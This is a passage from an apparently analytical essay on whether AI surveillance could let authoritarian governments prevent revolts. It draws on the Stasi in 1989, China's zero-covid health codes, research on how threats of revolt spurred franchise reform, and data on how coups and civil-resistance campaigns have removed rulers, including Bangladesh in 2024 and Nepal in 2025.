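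The Stasi's leaders sensed that something worse might be coming. On 31 August the minister, Erich Mielke, asked one of his generals whether "17 June" would break out tomorrow, according to Stasi Mediathek's *Dienstbesprechung zwischen Mielke und den Chefs der Bezirksverwaltungen*. He meant the uprising of 17 June 1953, which Soviet troops had crushed. Within weeks the opposition was growing so fast that it brought out more than half a million people in a single week, according to the Stasi Mediathek. That was two hundred times the membership the Stasi had counted in June.

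The Stasi's own reports make it doubtful that East Germany's rulers fell because frightened citizens had kept them uninformed. In *Herbst ’89 im Blick der Stasi*, a selection of the secret reports from autumn 1989, Münkel (2024) finds that the Stasi had informers in every opposition group, often tapped the leaders' phones, and knew their plans and disagreements. It also understood much of the public's anger, and reported on shortages, travel restrictions and the party's control of the news alongside its usual claims about Western infiltration. In September it warned that party members could hardly be told apart from other citizens.

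Some of this information reached the top. The party leader, Erich Honecker, received 50 of the Stasi's domestic reports in 1989 before his colleagues removed him on 18 October, and handwritten marks show that he looked at them. Yet the minutes of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, refer directly to a Stasi report at only one meeting that year. The Stasi also held some things back. The head of its reporting department kept a long report of 10 October on the demonstrations inside the ministry, although it was meant for several Politburo members. Münkel concludes that a lack of information from the Stasi does not explain the leadership's failure to respond.

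The turning point came in Leipzig on 9 October. According to Rappler (2014), the authorities had mobilised the army, hospitals had stocked blood, and the Stasi expected 30,000 protesters. About 70,000 came. *9 October in Leipzig* recounts that the 8,000 members of the security forces had no orders from Berlin to intervene and eventually withdrew. West German television spread news of the march through the country, and many people saw the march as a victory over the regime.

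Kuran's model explains part of this. The Stasi knew who would protest first but could not tell how many others would follow, so better software for identifying activists would have improved what it already did best. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* argues that no group organised the gathering on Leipzig's Karl Marx Square that day, so arresting organisers might not have prevented it.

Kuran's model does not explain why 8,000 armed men let the march go ahead. Police in Dresden had used a great deal of violence a few days earlier without ending the protests. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear to Honecker that he would not send Soviet troops again, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What's the tipping point for revolution?* (2009). East Germany is therefore at least as good an example for those who think that rulers depend on people willing to use force. Lian's *Authoritarian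 AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) makes the same point, arguing that "seeing is not enforcing" because a regime's agents can shirk or disobey.

### Health codes and blank paper in China

Anastasopoulos and Lian rely mainly on the example of China during the pandemic. Under its zero-covid policy, an app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter a public place or leave home. Some harmless people received red codes by mistake and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. Officials in Henan also reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red deliberately.

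In October 2022 someone hung banners from the Sitong Bridge in Beijing attacking China's leader. The next month people in several cities protested against lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without using any forbidden words. On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. The authorities then detained or put pressure on some of the protesters and suppressed public discussion of what had happened.

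Anastasopoulos and Lian interpret this case as threshold whiplash, in which rigid controls produced errors and grievances until the public rebelled and the government gave way. The case shows that automated coercion can create the unrest a government wants to avoid. The government had some of the world's most extensive surveillance, yet it changed course soon after protests, although economic strain and the cost of administering the controls also pushed it to do so.

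This episode is weaker evidence about whether AI can predict who will rebel. The health codes were meant to find people who might be infected, and much of the anger was about the lockdowns themselves, which would have been unpopular even if every code had been correct. The protests also did not remove anyone from power. The government made a concession on health policy, punished some of those who had demanded it, and kept its political controls.

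### Rulers who can live with errors

The calibration dilemma restrains a ruler only if false positives harm the ruler enough. In the city of one million, acting on every alert means acting against 10,000 harmless people to stop ten threats. The ruler benefits from doing so if missing one threat would be more than about 1,000 times as bad for the ruler as mistreating one harmless person. A ruler who expects to die in a successful revolt may therefore act on every alert, particularly if the police only telephone people or stop them from travelling for a day.

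The damage to the regime also depends on which innocent people are wrongly targeted. If errors fall on a minority that the majority distrusts, few others may object. The Chinese authorities detained far more Uyghurs than could plausibly have been plotting violence, so precision was evidently not essential to them. When errors affect people across the country, as those of the health codes did, the victims share a grievance and the damage can grow quickly.

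Police can also deter people without predicting anything. To detain people after the blank-paper protests, officers only had to find out who had been there. Anyone considering the next protest now has to expect the same. This deterrence works as long as the regime survives the protest and people expect it to. It would be much weaker in a cascade like the one in East Germany, where each new march made punishment less likely.

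Belief in surveillance may be enough to prevent revolt for a long time. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that the bluff can collapse, citing experiments in which people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But even fragile obedience can last longer than most rulers stay in power. East Germany went 36 years between its two major uprisings, with a secret police that worked largely from paper files. Research on Chinese police forces' purchases of face recognition, discussed below, measures more directly whether such systems reduce unrest.

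Violence is another substitute for accurate prediction, as Iran's rulers showed when they survived the uprising of January 2026 by shooting protesters.

### What better AI changes

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a government must also choose between letting software act on alerts alone, which multiplies its mistakes, and having people check every alert, which takes a lot of labor. Suppose a country the size of East Germany rescanned everyone each day with a 99% accurate system, and an analyst needed two hours to check each alert. The 160,000 daily false positives would occupy 40,000 analysts, equal to nearly half of the Stasi's full-time staff.

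That bottleneck is disappearing. AI agents in 2026 can search someone's messages, travel and contacts and write up a case with little supervision, and a government can run as many of them as its computers allow. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) argues that surveillance systems already amplify authoritarian power by making decisions with no human involved. The agents may also provide a fairly independent second check if they bring in evidence that the first system did not use, but if they only reread the same police file, they will repeat its errors faster.

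Because threats are rare, a single scan will probably still produce many false positives, but it no longer follows that a government could not sort through them. False positives were always less of a problem in detecting coups, because only a few officers could lead one.

The argument about distorted data still partly holds. A central government can now analyse camera footage and messages without waiting for local officials to summarise them. But it still has to learn from people who censor themselves, and its leaders still have to be willing to accept unwelcome findings, of which the Politburo had plenty in 1989.

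Dissidents' ability to adapt is one of the strongest reasons to doubt that AI can prevent revolt reliably. A modern model can often work out new slang from context, so it needs less retraining than Anastasopoulos and Lian assume, but it cannot monitor a conversation in a field with no phones nearby. Kuran identified a limit that is even harder to overcome, because most people in a revolutionary crowd did not plan to join it and left no plans to detect.

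A government may not need to predict who will protest. In the example of ten people, police who removed the second protester within minutes would stop the other eight from joining. AI that continuously monitored streets and messages could make such a response much faster. It would work best against the first small gathering, and less well against a protest like the one in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, when people had already been marching every Monday for several weeks and security forces were waiting for them at the station.

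## Whether threats of revolt have won political reform

If police could use AI to break up every protest while it was still small, how much the public lost would depend on what protests and revolts had been winning. Much of the evidence that a credible threat of revolt restrains rulers comes from times when rulers widened the vote or shared some power. Drawing on research on nineteenth-century Europe and modern Africa, Aidt, Leon and colleagues conclude in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats have systematically triggered such reforms.

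It is difficult to test whether threats of revolt have won reform because nobody measured how frightened rulers were. Unrest and reform can also share a cause, such as the spread of liberal ideas, and people may riot because they already expect reform. Researchers have therefore looked for differences in unrest caused by events that had little to do with local politics, such as a drought or a revolution in another country.

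### The Swing riots and the Reform Act of 1832

In 1830 at most 3% of the English population could vote, and industrial cities such as Manchester had no members of Parliament of their own. That August farm labourers began to riot in Kent, and over the following months the riots spread across southern England. Labourers smashed threshing machines, burned haystacks and sent threatening letters in the name of a mythical Captain Swing. The general election of spring 1831 was in effect a referendum on parliamentary reform. The Whigs, who supported reform, increased their share of English seats from 42.9% to 56.6%, and the Reform Act became law a year later.

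Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, asked whether voters who had seen the riots at first hand were more likely to support reform. They counted how many of 2,818 riots took place within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the Whigs' results, allowing for earlier elections, local patronage, employment and population. Each extra riot nearby raised the Whigs' share of a constituency's seats by 0.47 percentage points. For the average constituency, this came to 5.2 points of an actual 13.7-point rise. Riots more than 50 km away had no clear effect. As a check, they looked at the 1830 election, held before most of the riots, and found that the Whigs had done no better where riots later broke out.

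Their other methods gave larger estimates. Constituencies with more than one riot nearby elected about 14 points more Whigs than similar constituencies with one or none. The riots had spread along the roads from Sevenoaks, a village in Kent, so Aidt and Franck also predicted the number of riots near each constituency using its walking time from Sevenoaks, and estimated the effect of the predicted riots. The result was about five times their first estimate, enough to account for the whole Whig gain. They conclude that the Whigs would not have won their majority without the riots.

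That conclusion depends on the larger estimates. If the riots added only 5.2 points, the Whigs would still have won about 51% of English seats without them. The estimate based on walking time is also the easiest to doubt, because places far from Sevenoaks are mostly in the north and west. If voters in the south-east had some other reason to turn to the Whigs, this method would attribute their votes to the riots. *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* (Saiegh 2024) argues that the estimates differ because Aidt and Franck ignored how the riots' effects varied from place to place. Saiegh concludes that the evidence does not show that the riots were instrumental in passing the Act, or that voters supported the Whigs because they feared revolution.

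Even if Aidt and Franck are right, the rioters gained nothing directly. The Act increased the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and the new voters were property owners. The labourers still had no vote, and the Whig government had used troops against them. Aidt and Franck think existing voters wanted to satisfy discontented members of the middle and upper classes who might otherwise have used the riots to start a revolution. They add that the Whig leaders already favoured reform, and that without the riots Parliament would surely have been reformed at some point, "but not in 1832".

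### Revolutions in neighbouring countries

*Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) tests whether the threat of revolution led governments across Europe to extend the vote between 1820 and 1938. It measures the threat to each country by revolutions in other countries, since news of a revolution can frighten rulers and encourage their opponents. In March 1848, for example, the king of Denmark, who had been following the spread of revolution across central Europe, promised a crowd outside his palace reforms that included a wider vote.

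Aidt and Jensen studied 16 major revolutionary events and, in most of their tests, gave more weight to those nearby. In 12 western European countries, one more revolution abroad was associated with an increase of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. It also raised the odds of a major reform that year by 75%. For example, a 5% chance of reform would rise to about 8%. The effect was weaker in countries farther from the revolution and in those with more unequal incomes, where the rich had more to fear from poor voters.

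The main weakness is that news of a revolution reached most of Europe in the same year, which makes it hard to separate fear of revolution from, say, a wave of enthusiasm for liberal ideas that year. Differences between countries and between years account for 98% of the variation in Aidt and Jensen's simplest measure of the threat. When they compared countries within single years, using the measure weighted by distance, the effect was slightly smaller and less certain.

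### Droughts and riots in Africa

In Togo in 1991, after months of strikes and street clashes, President Gnassingbé Eyadéma legalised opposition parties and agreed to a national conference on democracy. *The Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Aidt and Leon, 2014) tested whether riots often led to such changes in 41 sub-Saharan African countries between 1990 and 2007. Aidt and Leon counted days of rioting from news reports and measured political change using a standard database that scores how democratic each country is.

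Aidt and Leon used drought, defined as a year with rainfall in the lowest fifth, to separate the effect of riots from that of their political causes. Droughts led to more rioting in the following year. By causing riots, a drought added 16.7 percentage points to the chance that a political transition would begin the year after. The average chance was 5.7%. Most of the 43 transitions were towards democracy. The result was similar when they counted only the 28 in which the government had made concessions.

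One dry year seems unlikely to nearly quadruple the chance of a transition. Drought predicted riots only weakly, which makes the estimate imprecise. A drought can also damage a government without any riots, for instance by making it depend on foreign donors who demand elections. Aidt and Leon controlled for changes in national income, but this would not capture the donors' influence. Mellon's objection to studies that use rain, discussed above, applies here too.

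Togo also shows how little power a ruler may lose by making a concession. The opposition boycotted the presidential election because it expected fraud, and Eyadéma won 96% of the vote. He was still president when he died in 2005.

### Fewer seats for restless peasants

In 1864, three years after it freed the serfs, Russia created elected local assemblies called *zemstva*. The assemblies could raise taxes and spend them on schools and health care. The law fixed how many seats in each district went to landowners, urban property owners and peasants. The peasants' share averaged 41% but ranged from 15% to 69%.

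Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, asked whether peasants received more seats in districts where they had often rebelled. For each of 365 districts, they calculated the share of years from 1851 to 1863 with any recorded peasant unrest. Peasants had fewer seats where unrest had been more frequent. The difference was small in a simple comparison, with their share of seats about one percentage point lower in a fairly restless district than in a fairly quiet one.

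Records of unrest are incomplete, which tends to hide any real effect, so Dower and colleagues also predicted unrest from the share of serfs in each district's population. With this method, the peasants' estimated share of seats was 48.3% in the quieter district and 38.5% in the more restless one. This larger estimate is valid only if serfdom affected the number of seats solely through unrest. Officials might instead have given former serfs fewer seats because they thought them less fit to govern than other peasants. Dower and colleagues found no sign of this in the historical record, and the estimate barely changed when they allowed for the number of rural schools. Predicting unrest from religious divisions gave similar but less precise results.

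Acemoglu and Robinson's model offers one explanation: frequent threats make promises believable, so rulers have less need to give people political power. Dower and colleagues adapted the model so that an elite can share any amount of power. The smallest share that prevents a revolt is

ρ = 1 − κ / [β(1 − q)]

Here ρ is the chance that the majority, rather than the elite, sets policy in any period, and κ is the fraction of income that a revolt would destroy. As before, β is the weight on next period's income and q is the chance that a revolt is possible. If β is 0.9 and κ is 0.3, the elite must give the majority a 58% chance of setting policy when q is 0.2, but only a 33% chance when q is 0.5. When q is 0.7, the elite can keep all the power, because promises of transfers are enough.

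Dower and colleagues then tested whether promises had taken the place of seats. If they had, frequent unrest should have brought peasants more public spending, above all in districts without an assembly. The researchers measured this spending by the number of new rural schools between 1860 and 1880, and found that in those districts, peasants who had often rebelled got fewer new schools. The model therefore predicts the pattern of seats correctly, but its explanation seems wrong.

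Dower and colleagues find it more plausible that officials did not want to give rebellious peasants access to state institutions, in case that helped them rebel again. In one restless district of Perm province, the authorities gave landowning nobles more seats than there were nobles eligible to fill them. Another possibility is that the central government, which paid for most of the troops sent against peasants, gave nobles in restless districts more power so that they would keep order themselves. On either account, unrest made the state more cautious about the peasants who had rebelled.

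### Reforms that provoked rebellion

Recent experience supported the officials' fears. Tsar Alexander II had said in 1856 that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to end from below. Yet when he abolished it in 1861, unrest rose sharply among the former serfs, while among other peasants it fell slightly, if at all.

Evgeny Finkel and Scott Gehlbach, two of Dower's co-authors, explain this in *Reform and Rebellion in Weak States* (2020). A government with few officials has to rely on local elites to carry out a reform, even when those elites stand to lose from it. In Russia, the nobles largely controlled how their estates were divided, and they arranged the division in their favour. The reform had led peasants to expect land on good terms, and they rebelled when they did not get it. Finkel and Gehlbach find similar patterns elsewhere, including in the Ottoman Empire's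 nineteenth-century reforms.

A ruler who expects this may decide that conceding is more dangerous than refusing. AI that kept order easily could make reform more likely, just as it could make Dahl's frightened ruler more tolerant. But the unrest in Russia was also a protest by peasants against nobles who were cheating them. Police who could have suppressed it easily would have made reform safer for the tsar, but they would also have let the nobles cheat the peasants at less risk.

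### Other reasons to share power

Fear of revolt was only one reason rulers widened the vote. Some politicians did it to gain supporters. The Whigs had wanted limited reform long before the Swing riots, partly because they expected the new voters to back them. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives, competing with the Liberals, extended the vote to many urban working men. Politicians can also use unrest against their rivals. Aidt and Franck mention that in 1884 Radical and Liberal leaders organised riots to put pressure on their own Whig allies. In such cases both the threat of revolt and competition within the elite contributed to reform, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused it.

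War is another explanation for reform, since governments that need mass armies have a reason to reward their soldiers. Aidt and Jensen found that being at war raised the share of men who could vote by 3.2 to 4.3 percentage points, more than a revolution abroad did. War had no clear effect on when reforms took place, however. Russia's reforms also followed its defeat in the Crimean War. AI that replaced soldiers would weaken this reason for reform even if it did nothing to prevent revolts.

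The evidence that changes in values led to reform is weaker, partly because values are difficult to measure. Aidt and Jensen counted each country's prominent liberal writers, at home and in exile, and found no significant link between their number and the size of the electorate. But a handful of writers is weak evidence of what most of the elite believed. Another theory is that growing wealth and education lead to democracy. Aidt and Franck, in *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, found limited support for this in the parliamentary votes on the Reform Act.

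All these accounts assume that rulers chose to share power. The political scientist Daniel Treisman disputes this in *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), a study of transitions to democracy since 1800. He finds that deliberate choice, whether from fear of revolution or for another reason, can explain at most about a third of them. In the rest, rulers were trying to keep power and made mistakes. Some called elections and lost, started wars that went badly, or began limited reforms that they could not control. Chile's dictator, Augusto Pinochet, lost a 1988 referendum he held on whether he should stay in office. AI that accurately forecast votes might therefore protect some dictators better than AI that stopped riots.

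Many of the transitions Treisman studied removed the ruler, whereas Aidt and his co-authors mostly studied concessions by rulers who stayed. Threats could therefore have won many partial reforms even if most full transitions resulted from rulers' mistakes. Classifying the cases also takes judgment, because a ruler who concedes too late may have both feared revolt and made a mistake.

### Timing and extent

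The evidence is strongest for the claim that threats affected when reform happened. Aidt and Franck make this claim about 1832, and Aidt and Jensen found that reforms tended to follow revolutions abroad. Aidt and Leon's results also concern changes that began within a year or so of the riots. But Toke Aidt co-wrote all three studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

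It is less clear that threats made reforms more generous. Aidt and Jensen found that revolutions abroad increased the share of men who could vote, but they note that frightened elites tried to concede as little as possible. Britain gave the vote to people other than the rioters, and Russia gave the most restless peasants the fewest seats. Fear may persuade a government to reform but make it wary of giving power to the people it fears.

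So if AI removed the threat of revolt, some reforms might still happen, but much later. None of the four studies estimates the delay. A delay of forty years may be little better than no reform for someone without a vote.

### How far the history carries over

All four studies compare places or times with more and less unrest. None includes a government that knew a revolt was impossible, so they cannot show how such a government would behave. Slightly reducing the threat of revolt might have a small effect, and removing it completely a very large one, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

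Rulers in the past also knew much less about their subjects. In 1830 England had few professional police outside London, and the riots overwhelmed local forces. Voters learned how angry the labourers were by seeing barns burn. Aidt and Leon treat riots as a signal from which a government learns how much danger it is in. A government that read its citizens' messages could learn of their anger without a riot. It might then make concessions earlier, or arrest the organisers and concede nothing.

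Aidt and Jensen's model suggests that rulers who fear revolt extend the vote only if repression would cost them more than all they would ever lose by sharing power. Suppose that sharing power would cost an elite 1 unit a year, worth 10 units over the whole future. If a crackdown cost 12 units, the elite would extend the vote, but if AI reduced that cost to 8, they would order the crackdown, even though the people would be just as angry and as ready to revolt. So AI could end this kind of concession without preventing unrest, by reducing the cost of suppressing it.

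Better information could also help rulers choose whom to reward. The Russian officials who allotted seats probably had police reports on rural unrest, though these would have arrived late and missed much of it. With current data on every district, a government could much more precisely give loyal areas a real share of power and withhold it from restless ones. People in the restless areas would then have almost no influence over the reformed system they lived under.

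## How coups and mass movements have removed rulers

People left out of a reform may try to remove the ruler instead. They can march, take up arms, vote or persuade the army to act, and AI that prevented violence would affect some of these methods more than others. How far it would entrench rulers depends partly on which methods have removed rulers in the past and what kind of government followed.

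### How dictators have lost office

Svolik identified 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them fell.

| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed the leader | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising removed the leader | 32 | 11% |
| The leader stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
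| An assassin killed the leader | 20 | 7% |
| A foreign power intervened | 16 | 5% |

The table covers only rulers who were forced out, not those who died naturally, lost an election or handed power to an heir. Svolik calls any removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 counts. Software looking for suspicious troop movements would have missed that plot, but monitoring the Soviet leaders' phone calls might have revealed it.

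Since the Cold War, coups have accounted for a smaller share of autocrats' removals and mass revolts for a larger one. Political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, quoted in The Dish's *It's A Revolutionary Era After All* (2014), found that coups accounted for as much as half of all removals of autocrats in the 1960s and 1970s but less than 10% in the decade or so before 2014. Meanwhile, the share of autocrats who fell to mass protests, uprisings, strikes or riots tripled from 4% to 12%, according to Good Authority's *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*. Between 2010 and 2012, the years of the Arab uprisings, the share was one in four.

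In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) extended the data to 2019 and looked at how long-serving dictators leave office. Among those who had ruled for at least twenty years, excluding monarchs, 31% died in office, revolts removed 24%, and coups removed 10%. Among those who had also concentrated power in their own hands, 40% died in office, protests removed 20%, and civil wars removed 13%, more than coups did.

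These figures understate the role of soldiers, because Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count a removal as a coup only if there was no large-scale mobilisation. If the army pushes a president out after mass protests, they count it as a revolt. They add that security forces usually finish a revolt, either by refusing to protect the leader or by intervening. The growing importance of revolts is therefore consistent with the view that rulers depend on their enforcers. It suggests that insiders now seldom move against an entrenched ruler until mass protests give them an opportunity.

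### When the regime falls with the ruler

In 1981 Islamist gunmen assassinated Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, hoping to end the secular regime. Hosni Mubarak, from Sadat's inner circle, succeeded him, and the regime lasted another thirty years. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, use this case to explain why they record the fall of regimes separately from that of leaders. They identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Only about 45% of leadership changes also brought down the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

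Geddes and colleagues call a regime's end coerced if it came through a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion, and uncoerced if it came through an election or a change of rules by insiders. Fewer than one in five coerced endings produced a democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of uncoerced ones.

We can't safely conclude that AI which prevented coerced endings would do little harm to democracy, for two reasons. First, coerced endings include peaceful uprisings, so the category doesn't measure violence. (A separate comparison, based on deaths during the transition, does show that regimes which fell without bloodshed were more likely to become democracies.) Second, the rulers who agreed to an election were probably the ones whose countries had the best prospects for democracy anyway. Coercion ended more than 80% of the regimes dominated by one person and more than 60% of those dominated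 by a single party, and opponents of these regimes may have had no way to win power through an election.

In Dahl's account, some rulers refuse to tolerate an opposition because they fear what will happen to them if they lose power. Geddes and colleagues also provide figures on what happened to dictators who lost power. Of those who ruled personally, 69% faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of those who led a dominant party. Both kinds of leader were much more likely to escape all three if a democracy replaced their regime than if a new dictatorship did. Among leaders of party-based regimes, 80% escaped when democracy followed and 36% when a new dictatorship did. Among personal dictators, the figures were 36% and 16%.

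### Voting out leaders who weaken democracy

Elected leaders who weaken democracy have mostly left office through elections and term limits rather than coups or mass movements. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Corrales and Stokes 2026) examines 27 episodes since 1999 in which a president or prime minister eroded a democracy from within. In 20 of them, the leader left office before establishing a full dictatorship, and in 15 of those 20, the successor stopped or reversed the erosion. Six leaders lost elections, including Viktor Orbán in Hungary in April 2026 after sixteen years in power. Term limits forced out another six. Impeachment was much less effective because such leaders usually have a majority in the legislature.

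Protests outside election season rarely removed these leaders directly. In Ukraine, however, Viktor Yanukovych gave up the presidency in 2014 after months of demonstrations. In Turkey, the 2013 Gezi Park protests gave the government an opportunity to increase repression. Preventing political violence would do little to stop voters from removing a leader who accepts election results. But these leaders spent an average of nine years in office, long enough to install a surveillance system and change who controls it.

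### Armed and unarmed campaigns

Where voters cannot remove a ruler, opponents must choose between fighting and civil resistance. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth compared the success rates of the two across 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to change a regime, end an occupation or secede. They defined a campaign as a sustained series of actions with recognisable leaders, which ruled out isolated riots. They also excluded movements with narrower aims, such as the American civil rights movement.

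Stephan and Chenoweth drew the unarmed campaigns from the literature on civil resistance, checked them against other sources, and asked experts whether any were missing. Most of the armed campaigns came from a database of wars that requires at least 1,000 battle deaths. They classed a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Substantial concessions short of the aim, such as limited autonomy, counted as limited success. They found that 53% of the unarmed campaigns and 26% of the armed ones succeeded.

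Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the record to 2019, with 325 unarmed campaigns and 303 armed ones. This version required success within a year of the campaign's peak. The outcomes of those that had ended were similar to before:

| Outcome | Unarmed campaigns | Armed campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

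Stephan and Chenoweth's explanation is that unarmed campaigns attract more people, and that shooting unarmed people leads outsiders to condemn the government and makes soldiers and officials less willing to serve it. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean similarly expect large unarmed movements to threaten a leader more than violence does, because a mass refusal to cooperate makes a country harder to govern and raises the risk that members of the ruling coalition will defect.

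The evidence on defection is mixed. In the 2008 study, campaigns that produced large-scale defections in the security forces were more than four times as likely to succeed. Soldiers had defected in 52% of the successful unarmed campaigns, compared with 32% of the successful armed ones. But Stephan and Chenoweth found no significant effect when they tested directly whether unarmed methods made defection more likely. They suggest that their measure missed officials and civilians who changed sides. Nearly half of the successful unarmed campaigns involved no mass defection by soldiers, so an army of machines that always obeyed would not necessarily have saved those rulers.

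### Why campaigns have failed more often since 2010

The success rate of unarmed campaigns stayed above 40% from the 1960s until about 2010 and reached 65% in the 1990s. Chenoweth finds that since 2010, fewer than 34% of unarmed campaigns and 8% of armed ones have succeeded. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab estimates that governments have defeated about 90% of mass movements that demanded democracy since 2010. That is a narrower group than Chenoweth's, which includes any movement trying to remove a national leader or win independence.

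Governments may have learned to handle protest. They now expect peaceful movements to be dangerous, and they infiltrate them, divide them or provoke them into violence. Chenoweth accepts some of this but puts more weight on changes in the movements. The average campaign at its peak involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s and 1.3% after 2010. Organisers can use social media to fill a square within days, without the months of preparation that would let them negotiate, keep discipline or call a general strike. Organising online also makes it easier for the police to see who is involved.

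These explanations are hard to separate. If the police arrest the people who would have recruited others, a movement will be smaller at its peak, and in the data its failure will look like a result of low participation. Activists also launched 96 unarmed campaigns in the 2010s, up from the previous record of 60 in the 2000s. If organising became so easy that weaker movements took to the streets, the success rate would have fallen even if no government had become better at repression. The increase suggests that the governments of the 2010s, taken together, were defeating movements after they formed rather than preventing them from forming.

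### Movements missing from the data

The comparison may overstate how often civil resistance succeeds, because a movement that the police break up in its first week leaves few records. Stephan and Chenoweth call this the major limitation of their study. If, for every 100 unarmed campaigns on the list, governments had crushed another 96 too early for anyone to record them, the true success rate would be 51 out of 196, or 26%, the same as for armed campaigns. But the armed list has a similar gap, since it would usually also leave out a rebellion that the army put down before 1,000 people had died.

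This gap matters more to the question about AI than to the dispute over tactics, because the missing cases are the ones in which preventive repression worked best. If AI made early arrests more effective, more movements would be missing from the record. The success rate of the rest might even rise, so nobody could tell from that rate alone that protest had become harder.

Critics also doubt that peaceful methods caused the higher success rate. One contributor to the forum discussion *Civil resistance and the 3.5% rule* points out that people choose their methods according to their chances. If dissidents take up arms mainly where peaceful protest is hopeless, armed campaigns will fail more often even if violence is no less effective. Chenoweth has replied that dissidents know too little about their chances for this to affect the results much, and that the 2011 book with Stephan tested the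 point statistically.

Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the book's results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* They report that the book misstated some findings in its own favour, that modest changes to the models altered the results, and that the instrumental-variable estimates relied on implausible assumptions. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for saying that unarmed campaigns are substantially more effective. They add that their results are not evidence that nonviolence backfires.

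Unarmed campaigns may have succeeded more often because they took place in countries where winning was easier. That is a serious objection to using these figures to advise rebels to disarm, but it matters less for the question of which routes AI might close. For that question, it is enough to know how often each route has succeeded, whatever the reason. Because the two groups of campaigns were about the same size, the higher success rate of unarmed campaigns means they have won roughly twice as many outright victories.

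### Riots within peaceful movements

A campaign can count as unarmed even if some of its supporters throw stones or burn buildings. About 40% of the unarmed campaigns in Chenoweth's data had such a violent fringe. The share was between 30% and 35% from the 1970s until 2010, then rose to more than half. Chenoweth argues that violent fringes usually harm a movement, because they give the government an excuse for indiscriminate repression and make it harder to present the protesters as innocent victims. Wasow's findings on the American riots of the 1960s are consistent with this.

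The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley reached a different conclusion in 2018. They studied 103 non-democratic countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that riots were associated with political liberalisation. One of their examples is Egypt in January 2011, where crowds attacked police stations across the country. The attacks helped drive the police from the streets, and the government had to rely on an army that would not fire for it. The crowd in Tahrir Square was mostly peaceful, but it might not have held the square against a police force at full strength.

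Both accounts could be right. A riot can exhaust the police within a day but lose the movement sympathy over the following months, so it may help where only the police protect the ruler and hurt where the outcome depends on voters. We can't infer from either result what would have happened to the same movements if somebody had removed only the stone-throwers. That would be difficult to work out even for a single country, as two recent revolts show.

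### Bangladesh in 2024

The protests in Bangladesh began over a rule that reserved 30% of government jobs for descendants of veterans of the 1971 war of independence. A court restored the rule in June 2024, and from the start of July students held marches and sit-ins and blocked roads. The violence started in mid-July, when members of the ruling party's student wing attacked protesters in Dhaka, the capital, and police shot students. Protesters then set fire to public buildings, including the state broadcaster's headquarters. The government cut off the internet, imposed a curfew and sent in the army.

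On 21 July the Supreme Court abolished most of the quota. By then the killings had become the main grievance, and in early August the students demanded that the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, resign. On 4 August about 90 people died, including more than a dozen police officers whom a crowd killed at their station. The students called on the whole country to march on Dhaka the next day. That night the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, and his commanders decided that soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. Huge crowds walked into the capital on 5 August, and Hasina fled by helicopter to India.

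The UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people died in the six weeks or so from 1 July, most of them shot by the security forces. The state committed far more of the violence than the protesters did. The protesters' violence probably strained the police, but the army had to decide whether to stop a march by unarmed people, which it could have done only by massacring them. If a system had prevented every killing by either side, the students might have won only a court ruling on job quotas, and Hasina might have stayed in office.

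Muhammad Yunus, an economist and Nobel laureate, led an interim government that banned the activities of Hasina's party. That party's old rival, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, won the February 2026 election. According to Garden News' *Gen Z protests erupt globally but their political direction remains uncertain*, the student coalition that had led the revolt immediately contested the result.

### Nepal in 2025

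Nepal's government fell faster. The country was an electoral democracy, but the same few ageing party leaders took turns as prime minister. In early September 2025, while young people were using social media to mock the luxurious lives of politicians' children, the government blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook and YouTube. On 8 September thousands marched on parliament in Kathmandu, some in school uniform. Some protesters broke into the grounds, and police opened fire. Nineteen people died that day.

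The government lifted the ban that night, but the protests continued. On 9 September crowds burned the parliament building, the Supreme Court, politicians' houses and the main government complex, the Singha Durbar, which RANE's *Worldwide, Gen Z Protesters May Be Disappointed With Their Success* (2025) shows in flames. The prime minister, K.P. Sharma Oli, resigned the same day. The army, which had largely stayed out of the unrest, took control of the streets that evening, and its chief began talks with the protesters about who should govern.

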